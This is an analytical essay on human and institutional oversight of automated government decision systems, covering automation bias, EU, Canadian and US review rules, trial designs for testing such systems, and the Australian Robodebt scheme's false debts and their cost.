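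Officers and judges may have had similar reasons for these opposite responses to software. An officer who ignores a correct match lets a wanted person walk away, and a judge who releases a dangerous defendant may see the result in the news. Decision-makers get into much less trouble for an unnecessary stop or a needless month in jail. If this explanation is right, reviewers will tend to catch the mistakes that could embarrass them and miss those that harm only the person they are judging. The studies do not test this explanation directly, and a judge may sometimes know something important that the score leaves out.

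The example of the judges also shows why disagreement rates are a bad measure of oversight. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. Suppose software is right in 95 cases out of 100, and an agency expects staff to override 10 to prove that their review is real. At least five of those overrides must be wrong, so a rule meant to prevent over-trust would make staff trust the software too little.

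### Review as a reason to skip other safeguards

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, writes that the US Department of Homeland Security cites the presence of a reviewer to avoid other requirements. Federal policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment and a chance to appeal. A system counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. In its inventory, the department says that several tools presumed to be high-impact are not, because staff don't fully rely on their output.

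One of these tools is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the AI only reports that something is there. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so where they go depends on the alerts. Agents who respond to an alert can see whether the tower mistook an animal for a person, but they can't correct it when it misses someone and sends no alert.

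Froude goes further and argues that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. That is probably true, but if any influence were enough to make a tool high-impact, nearly every tool would qualify and the category would be of little use. A better objection is that the presence of a reviewer doesn't show how much the software influences decisions, though the department treats it as if it does. To find out, the department would have to compare what agents do with and without the software's output.

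The EU's highest court considered what reviewers did in practice in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. Bank employees formally decided who got a loan, but the court treated the score as an automated decision because the employees systematically relied on it, according to Barot (2024) in *Believing or doubting*, an article from the research lab of France's data protection regulator. This approach makes it harder for an institution to satisfy the law with a token reviewer, but it could also encourage staff to overrule good advice to appear independent.

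### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out the EU's requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers, who develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

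For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because students in Skitka's study made as many errors in pairs as alone. EU or national lawmakers who consider the requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border agencies from it, which may remove the protection where a false match does the most harm.

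These duties address several of Green's complaints about empty review, but they don't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A deployer could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button without finding out whether they notice errors. Green cites a review which found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

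### Making the check better

Green agrees that better-designed reviews could help and that it is unclear how much. One of the more promising ideas is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. An agency that chose its software based on staff preferences could easily reject the safest version.

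Deciding first can also produce the opposite error. Barot points out that people who have already made a decision may find it hard to change their minds. The physicians who tested CORA, the medical language model, answered each question before seeing its advice and still made both kinds of error. That study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether deciding first helped.

Barot also describes an arrangement in which the person and the AI decide independently and a third party settles their disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from which. This keeps the AI from influencing the first person's judgment, but it takes a lot of work. If the doctor who is right 80% of the time and the software that is right 90% of the time made independent errors, they would disagree on 260 of every 1,000 patients. Doctors would have to settle those disagreements as well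 as make 1,000 first readings. A hospital might accept the extra work to catch more cancers, but not if it bought the software to save doctors' time.

Training is cheaper and easier to require. Green accepts that training can reduce some forms of automation bias but not eliminate the problem. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that the effect of using a system can build up over time. In the research, people relied more on systems that gave direct answers, and this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious mistakes. A test at the end of a training course would therefore not show how well someone reviews outputs six months later. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can detect failures after they have used a system repeatedly.

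An agency could do this by mixing known mistakes into the normal work, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the agency plants a mistake in one of every 100 cases, reviewers will come across about 11 times as many mistakes and have more reason to keep looking. The agency can also estimate what share of mistakes reviewers catch. If they find 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the true share is probably between about 67% and 89%. This estimate is only useful if planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. The agency must also remove any planted mistakes that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

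The procedure for overriding a system matters too. Allegheny County, in Pennsylvania, has required staff who override its child welfare risk score to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier, and people correct fewer mistakes when a correction takes extra work. Asking staff for a short reason whether they agree or override would remove that imbalance. An evaluation that Green cites found that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the score's errors, so people in a real agency can sometimes correct a system's mistakes as the policies expect.

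### How many cases one person can check

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check exam answers that an AI had graded. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge. The researchers studied how people experienced the task and did not establish which approach catches the most mistakes. Checking only borderline cases would miss any mistakes the AI made with confidence.

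Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and others proposed for an effective overseer. The person must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act and want to do the job properly. An institution can grant the power to intervene by changing its policy. The other conditions depend on time, which becomes expensive as the number of cases grows. Suppose fraud software flags 10,000 claims a week, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. A caseworker with a 37.5-hour week can review 150 claims, so the agency needs 67 caseworkers. At 15 seconds per claim it needs only two, but they could do little more than glance at the software's answer.

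Some conditions cannot be met even with enough staff. Engineers often adopt automation because it performs better than people, and then ask the same people to judge when it is wrong. Reviewers can still do this well if they have information the software lacks, such as an alibi or a claimant's explanation. But a border guard who has only a traveller's face and a lie detector's score has nothing to check the score against.

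Staff cuts can also make review impossible. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an adviser at the US border agency spoke in favour of human review at the same event. Rojas was talking about AI agents that do IT work, not decisions on farm aid or food benefits. He wanted to give the agents as few privileges as possible and monitor the networks they use, so that a mistake would do limited damage even if nobody had approved the action. A benefits agency could apply the same idea by letting software approve claims on its own but not refuse them. The agency would pay some claims it shouldn't, but caseworkers would have more time for claims that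 might be refused.

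## What should be shown before a system is deployed?

How much evidence an institution should ask for before deploying a system depends on what people gain if it works and what they lose if it doesn't. For example, a benefits agency that lets software approve claims but not refuse them limits the harm the software's mistakes can do to claimants. It can reasonably start using the software on weaker evidence than an agency whose software cuts off people's income.

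### The evidence threshold

Suppose a working system would bring a benefit *B* compared with the present way of making decisions, and a failing one would do harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the system works, deploying it brings an average gain of *pB* and an average loss of (1 − *p*)*H*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 10 and *H* is 90, an institution should be more than 90% sure that the system works. If *B* and *H* are equal, it needs to be only 50% sure.

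A rule that demands the same certainty for every system will therefore lead to both kinds of mistake. The table shows what happens if a government requires 80% certainty for two imaginary systems.

| | Software that stops benefits | Software that sorts scans by urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if it works, harm if it fails | 10 and 90 | 50 and 50 |
| Threshold | 90% | 50% |
| Probability that it works | 85% | 70% |
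| Average result of deploying it | 8.5 − 13.5 = −5 | 35 − 15 = +20 |
| Decision under the 80% rule | Deploy | Refuse |

Both decisions are wrong. A stricter rule would keep out the benefits software but also more tools like the scan sorter, and a looser rule would let in more of both.

Over-trust and under-trust distort the estimate of *p*. An approver who has just watched a good demonstration will set it too high, and one who remembers a scandal may set it too low. People can also misjudge the stakes. An official who expects blame for failures but no credit for successes will exaggerate *H*, while a department that counts its own savings but not the claimant's lost rent will understate it. Institutions can rarely quantify any of this exactly, but rough estimates at least show whether people disagree about the evidence or about the stakes. The formula can't settle objections unrelated to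 performance, such as a claimant's wish for a decision from someone accountable.

A system can also be tested before the decision is made. If a perfect test could show whether the benefits software works, the agency would deploy it only if it passed, for an average gain of 0.85 × 10 = 8.5. Without the test, the agency would refuse the software and gain nothing, so the test is worth up to 8.5. For the scan sorter, a perfect test would raise the average gain from 20 to 35, so it is worth up to 15. Testing can make sense even when the evidence already favours deployment, as long as the cost and delay don't outweigh the gain.

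### Green's institutional oversight

Green proposes that governments rely on institutional oversight instead of trusting individual reviewers to catch mistakes. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify using one at all and then get approval.

The agency would first write a report that justifies the algorithm. Some uses would fail immediately because they cross a "red line". Green includes police facial recognition and predictive policing here because he thinks they violate basic rights however accurate they are. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs a lot of discretion if officials have to weigh conflicting goals in cases that nobody could classify in advance. An algorithm is trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests on the task and outsiders can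 inspect its code, its data and how its developers built it. Green wants stricter tests where mistakes do more harm, which agrees with the threshold formula.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely by itself | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

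Calculating a pension from a contribution record needs little discretion, so a well-tested program could do it. Green warns that too much human involvement might make the results worse. A border guard needs a lot of discretion to judge a traveller, and the evidence for iBorderCtrl's lie detector was poor, so the guard should decide alone. Choosing which reports of child abuse to investigate also needs discretion, but a well-tested algorithm could help if research showed that it improved the choices.

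People remain the default decision-makers in three of the four cells, although nobody has to show that they decide well. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still reform in other ways. But if an agency can reject an algorithm without measuring its own mistakes, it has little reason to reform.

If people will work with the algorithm, the report must also include evidence that they can work together. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the system, and a plan for monitoring it after launch. The agency should assume that human review won't work until the experiments show otherwise. In 2022, Green knew of no policy that required such tests.

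The agency would then publish the report and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting before voting. National agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded.

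A vote can decide whether a community accepts a use of AI, but it is a poor test of whether the system works. In the experiment by Kreps and colleagues, public support for AI depended only weakly on its accuracy. An independent test of the system before the vote would help a council decide.

### Which mistake each rule guards against

Existing rules cover parts of Green's proposal, and most of them guard mainly against over-trust.

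| Rule | What an institution must do before use | Error it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| EU prohibitions | Nothing it could show would be enough | Over-trust |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | Describe who could be harmed and how it would respond | Over-trust |
| Canada's directive | Publish a risk score and, above the lowest level, an expert review | Over-trust |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test the system and compare it with existing processes | Both |
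| Proposals for US states | Ask whether to use AI at all | Over-trust |

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The weak science of emotion recognition supports a ban, but the science is no better in places the ban doesn't cover. Elsewhere the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, along with lie detectors at the border, so institutions can use both under certain conditions. Employees and students may need special protection because they can't easily refuse, but travellers at a border can't easily refuse either.

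A ban can also outlast the reasons for it. If someone developed a reliable method, employers still couldn't use it until lawmakers changed the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that the list of prohibitions has to stay under review.

Before putting an AI system to most high-risk uses, public bodies and some private organisations will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They don't have to show that it works better than the existing process, so a harmless but useless system could pass. The assessment also leaves out the harm that people do without the system, which could make a useful system look worse than it is.

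The amending law postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use before that December date into line, so an agency that launches fraud software in November 2027 could have nearly three years to comply. *AI Omnibus*, by the European legal advocacy group ECNL, predicts that some providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the new deadline. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the changes a rollback of safeguards before they apply. A public body can write down whom its software might harm without a technical standard, though lawmakers had a fair point that organisations can't easily meet standards that don't exist yet.

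### Canada's questionnaire and peer review

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score puts the system at one of four levels. Departments fill in the questionnaire when they start designing the system and again before launch, and publish the final result. According to *SCITUS* (2026), departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply.

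Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Software at level III also needs approval from the head of the department, and software at level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

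Departments score themselves, and the scoring has two weaknesses. First, a department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can take 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points is at 53% of the maximum, which is level III. The deduction lowers it to 45%, or level II, so the software could decide alone without the department head's approval. Second, the instructions tell departments that don't know an answer to choose the lowest-scoring option. So on a question about risk, a department that hasn't looked into a danger gets a lower score than one that has looked and found it.

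Expert review can correct some of these errors, because reviewers must check the level first. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert at levels II and III and two at level IV. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that 2023 amendments required departments to publish the findings before launch.

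Reviewers assess the department's documents and don't have to reproduce the system's results. They could notice that nobody had tested for bias, but might not discover that the system is inaccurate. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The report goes to the official in charge of the programme that would use the system, who may be keen to launch it.

### Memorandum M-25-21 and the American states

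In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It orders US federal agencies to remove barriers to AI, which addresses under-trust, and to take precautions with high-impact uses, which addresses over-trust. Before deployment, agencies must run tests that reflect real conditions and compare the expected benefits with those of existing processes. They must also document the possible effects of not using AI, which Canada's questionnaire and the EU's rights assessment don't clearly require. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

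Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer has to renew each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to grant waivers.

Agencies differ in their approach to waivers. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances". *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's own policy, even for prohibited uses.

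The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that state governments follow a consistent process that starts by asking whether to use AI at all. It argues that too many leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and go straight to planning how to introduce it. It offers a choice of mechanisms, since state governments differ, and asks states to base decisions on evidence and involve the people affected. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees in a survey it cites said their agency had made an AI application available, so many states would have to ask whether to use systems they already have. They should also ask whether to keep their existing procedures, because accepting at face value that caseworkers do well is the same mistake in the other direction.

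### Whether reviews stop anything

The American deadline of 3 April 2026 tested whether a review requirement makes agencies give up systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The State Department retired one it had been piloting. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements.

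Other agencies reclassified their systems instead of changing them. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two AI assistants. These may have been reasonable corrections, since an office assistant seldom decides anyone's rights, but reclassifying a system also removes the duty to test it. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, which use AI in some of the most serious decisions, had published no update.

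Pressure to apply the high-impact label more narrowly continued. Alder (2026) reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* that the government's personnel office said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. Under the memorandum, pre-employment screening is presumed high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

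The requirement probably stopped a few systems, but it is unclear whether reviewers found that these systems didn't work or agencies hadn't finished the paperwork. The count also misses any system that an agency dropped early because it expected the system to fail a review. Nobody appears to have compared similar agencies with and without a review, which would be the best way to measure its effect.

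The Canadian government's first AI register lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that the register describes what the technology does but obscures the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate it. They warn that such registers could turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise", in which people can see that a system exists but can't challenge it. They studied the register's descriptions and did not audit the systems, so their findings don't show how often Canadian reviews change a decision.

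The objection that reviews only produce paperwork is therefore plausible but unproven. Governments could test it by publishing how many proposals reviewers saw, changed and rejected. They could also make reviews harder to pass with paperwork alone by asking for a measured result, such as the share of wrong refusals with and without the system, and by giving someone outside the programme the power to block deployment.

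### A trial with three arms

To get such a result, an institution can randomly assign each case to be decided by staff alone, by the AI alone, or by staff with the AI's advice. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) similarly distinguishes how accurately a system predicts from how it changes decisions. Researchers can measure that change by comparing decisions made with and without the system.

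Suppose staff alone are right 80% of the time. The other two arms might produce any of these results:

| AI alone | Staff with AI | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | The AI helps, but staff reject good advice or follow it in the wrong cases |
| 60% | 70% | Staff over-trust the AI, and the institution should not deploy it in this form |
| 90% | 93% | Staff and the AI correct each other's mistakes |

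The trial needs the AI-alone arm because people with AI can do better than people alone but worse than the AI, as happened with the fake hotel reviews. If the institution tested only the AI, it would expect 90% in the first case, but its staff would achieve 84%.

The totals don't fully separate over-trust from under-trust among staff. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know how often staff accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. A random sample of staff could record their own answers before they see the AI's. Deciding first can change how people use advice, so the evaluator shouldn't ask all staff to do this unless they will also work that way after launch.

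The trial can also measure the approvers' trust. Before it starts, managers, staff and the purchasing panel could each write down the scores they expect. If the managers predict 95% for staff with AI and the result is 84%, they over-trusted the arrangement by 11 points. If a sceptical union representative predicts 75%, they under-trusted it by nine. Without written predictions, both could later believe they had been about right, much as METR's programmers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down.

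The institution should also decide in advance which outcomes count and how large a difference would justify deployment. It might require wrong refusals to fall by at least two percentage points, with no increase for any major group of claimants. If it instead looked at 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would appear statistically significant even if the AI made no difference. Small improvements take many cases to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84%, each arm needs about 1,400 cases. Detecting a rise to 82% takes about 6,000 per arm. Both numbers would be higher if each member of staff handled many of the cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

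The evaluator should have nothing to gain from either result. The reviewer required by M-25-21 is independent of the developers but works for the agency that wants the system. Canada's guide treats payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest, but few experts will run a large trial for free. It would be better for another public body to choose the evaluator, pay the same fee whatever the result, and publish the plan and the findings.

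It may be wrong to let an untested AI decide real cases alone. The evaluator can instead record what the AI would have decided and compare this with the right answer, much as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model for almost six months. This can measure accuracy, but not outcomes that depend on the decision, such as whether a child comes to harm after an agency decides not to investigate.

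*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, that gave some child protection workers an algorithm's advice while they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the agency's surveillance of Black children also fell. Workers did not follow the algorithm mechanically, and notes from their discussions suggest that the advice drew their attention to information the algorithm didn't cover.

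Grimon and Mills's trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone. They estimated how full automation would have performed and concluded that workers using the algorithm would do better. That estimate is weaker evidence than the trial's comparison of workers with and without the algorithm. The trial still meets the requirement in Green's table for decisions that need discretion, which is research showing that an algorithm helps people make them.

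### The cost of waiting, and other objections

The child protection trial also shows why delay can do harm. If an agency sees 100 such admissions a year and the algorithm would prevent 21, about two to five preventable admissions would occur during a review of one to three months, and 42 during a two-year wait.

A rule against over-trust can worsen under-trust, mainly by causing delay. The rule should therefore require the same evidence about the existing process and set a deadline by which the agency must deploy the system, refuse it with published reasons, or name the result it is waiting for. The risk of delay does not justify skipping the trial. Before Grimon and Mills ran theirs, nobody could have known that the algorithm would prevent injuries rather than cause them, and some children benefited during the trial.

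Vendors could also control the evidence. M-25-21 allows an agency without access to a system's code or model to send test data to the vendor and receive the results. A vendor that has seen the test cases could tune its product to them, so the memorandum recommends checking that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data. It would be safer for the agency to keep the cases secret and run the tests itself, which the memorandum also allows. Canada's directive goes further and requires the government to keep the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it.

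Expensive trials may also favour large vendors, because a small company may not be able to pay for one. Hospitals considering similar software could share the cost of one publicly funded trial, though each would still have to check the results on its own patients.

Software can also change before a trial is over. Epic released a new version of its sepsis model while researchers were still publishing tests of the old one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated impact assessment after a significant modification. In the United States, M-25-21 also requires a new review, and it defines a significant modification as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. But an agency may not know whether they are misleading until it tests again.

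A full trial for every update would be impractical and often unnecessary. The contract can forbid the vendor from changing the system without notice, and the agency can run each new version on the same secret cases as the last. If the versions give different answers in 60 of 2,000 cases, experts need to examine only those 60 to tell which version is better on that set. This check doesn't measure how staff behave with the new version, and they may stop looking for mistakes if it seems more reliable. After a large change, the agency would have to repeat at least the arm of the trial in which staff use the AI.

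### Starting small

Deploying a system in stages can reduce the harm from both waiting and deciding wrongly. An agency could first run the system without acting on its output, then give its advice to staff in a few offices, then to a random half of all offices, and finally to everyone. The agency would set in advance the result required for each step and the result that would make it stop.

Starting small lets an agency learn whether a system works while risking less harm, but it doesn't by itself lower the evidence threshold. Using the system on a tenth of cases divides both the benefit and the harm by ten, so *H*/(*B* + *H*) stays the same. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of working, with a yearly benefit of 10 if it works and a yearly harm of 90 if it fails. Deploying it everywhere would lose 20 on average in the first year, while using it on a tenth of cases would lose 2. If that year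 shows whether the system works, the agency can expand it if it does and drop it if it doesn't, for an average gain of 7 in every later year.

The calculation depends on the agency dropping a system that fails, which is harder once staff and budgets rely on it. It also assumes that running the system on a tenth of cases for a year is enough to show whether it fails. A mistake that affects one claimant in 50,000 probably won't appear in a stage with 5,000, so a system that could do rare but terrible harm needs other evidence as well. The people in the first stage also bear a risk for everyone else's sake, and a claimant can't easily go to another office.

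Agencies could also use a pilot to avoid review. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum precautions if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still take the precautions where practicable and let people opt out where possible. The exemption makes it easier to try a promising system, but the memorandum sets no maximum length or number of people. Setting a date on which the system stops unless it has met its targets would keep a pilot from becoming permanent by default.

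## Why are failing systems kept, and what gets them withdrawn?

An agency can approve a system with one signature, but withdrawing it can be harder. By the time the system fails, the agency may have lost the staff who used to do the work and spent the savings it expected. The people who can withdraw it are often the people who approved it. The Australian government's scheme to recover welfare debts ran for more than four years, although government lawyers had warned before it began that it might be unlawful.

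### What makes it hard to stop

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing choice because of what one has already put into it. Suppose an agency has spent $40 million on fraud software that doesn't work, and a repair would cost $10 million and bring benefits worth $6 million. The repair would lose $4 million, so the agency should stop. A manager who objects that stopping would waste the first $40 million is counting money that is gone either way. But if the repair would bring benefits worth $15 million, the agency should pay for it, even though the project as a whole would still lose money. Continuing with a failing project therefore doesn't by itself prove escalation of commitment. A better test is whether someone who had no part in the purchase would pay for the repair.

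The agency may also no longer have the staff to go back to deciding claims without the system. If its caseworkers have left, it has to recruit and train others, and a poor system can be better than nothing for the months that takes. Managers may therefore be telling the truth when they say they can't switch it off tomorrow, but this becomes an excuse if they don't start recruiting.

Missing data can make a failing system look successful. If fraud software wrongly accuses a family, and the family pays because it can't prove its innocence, the agency records the payment as money recovered. Unless someone checks a sample of these cases, the mistake counts as a success.

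Officials who withdraw a system have to explain why they approved it and why they didn't act sooner. Each month of delay adds to the harm and makes the explanation harder. A new manager can blame a predecessor, which is one reason to let someone who did not approve the system decide whether to withdraw it.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

The Australian debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt was meant to find people who had earned more than they declared while receiving benefits. According to the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the Department of Human Services had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious cases a year. Staff looked at each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers what they had paid.

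Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. Software compared the income people had declared with the figures their employers had given the tax office. If the two differed, the department sent the person a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If they didn't, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had named, often the whole year, and recalculated the person's benefit from this average. It did this although the benefit legally depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

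Suppose a student works full time for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. In each of the other 13, the student earns nothing and receives a $500 benefit. The student could have earned $200 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and would have lost 50 cents for each dollar above that. (These rates are invented.) The student earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

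| | Using actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $400 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

The student declared everything correctly and owes nothing. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill would come to $5,720.

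Averaging income is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year usually have uneven earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* adds that this was especially likely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Averaging could also miss real overpayments. At the same invented rates, someone who received the benefit all year and hid earnings of $1,300 in each of four fortnights would have been overpaid by $2,000. Averaged over the year, the hidden $5,200 is only $200 a fortnight, so the calculation would show no debt.

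Robodebt used a simple automated rule, not machine learning, and anyone could have checked it with a calculator. It is still relevant to AI because it shows how an institution can respond to evidence that a system is wrong. The main difference is that lawyers could see Robodebt's fault from a description of the method, whereas a fault in a machine-learning system may appear only when someone compares its output with the right answers in many cases. An agency that uses AI could therefore easily get less warning than Australian officials did.

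### The warnings and who dismissed them

The scheme involved two departments. Human Services ran it, while Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. The Royal Commission describes warnings to both.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers and policy staff advised that averaging might not fit the law, and that the debts might be wrong | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging |
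| 2015 | Only about 40% of people in the pilots made contact | Human Services expanded the scheme without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported false debts, and the main welfare charities' association wrote to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme, and the government attacked people who complained |
| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
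| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice completed or acted on it |

The low response in the pilots mattered because the department used averaging when people didn't reply. Many had moved since they last claimed, and the letters went to their old addresses. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version of the scheme.

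The tribunal did not publish decisions at its lowest level. An appeal by either department would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, but neither appealed. The official who ran Human Services' internal reviews admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in early 2017. In the resulting report, the Ombudsman criticised technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules matched the law. Ministers then cited the report against critics. Officials had falsely told the Ombudsman that the scheme had changed since the 2014 legal advice.

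The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigation cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred.

By early 2017 the government had enough evidence to stop Robodebt, and the Royal Commission concludes that it chose to "double down". This looks like escalation of commitment, in which people persist because of what they have already invested. But the government had also announced a package of measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and ministers had publicly defended the scheme. They may have persisted because they needed the savings or feared blame.

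The scheme still needed staff. Its online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries.

### How it ended and what it cost

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But government lawyers had also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It settled the second case soon afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income data could not prove a debt.

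The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action led to about A$112 million more in payments in 2022. After an appeal, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Minister Shorten quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that running the scheme and winding it back had cost A$971 million, or A$565 million after savings (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The 2026 compensation takes the net cost above A$1 billion.

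### What ended other systems

Robodebt ended after court action, but other systems have ended for different reasons. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers, from the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents. Governments had already put 31 of the systems into use. They stopped nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition in places that may never have used it.

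Most cases had several causes, so the numbers in this table add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
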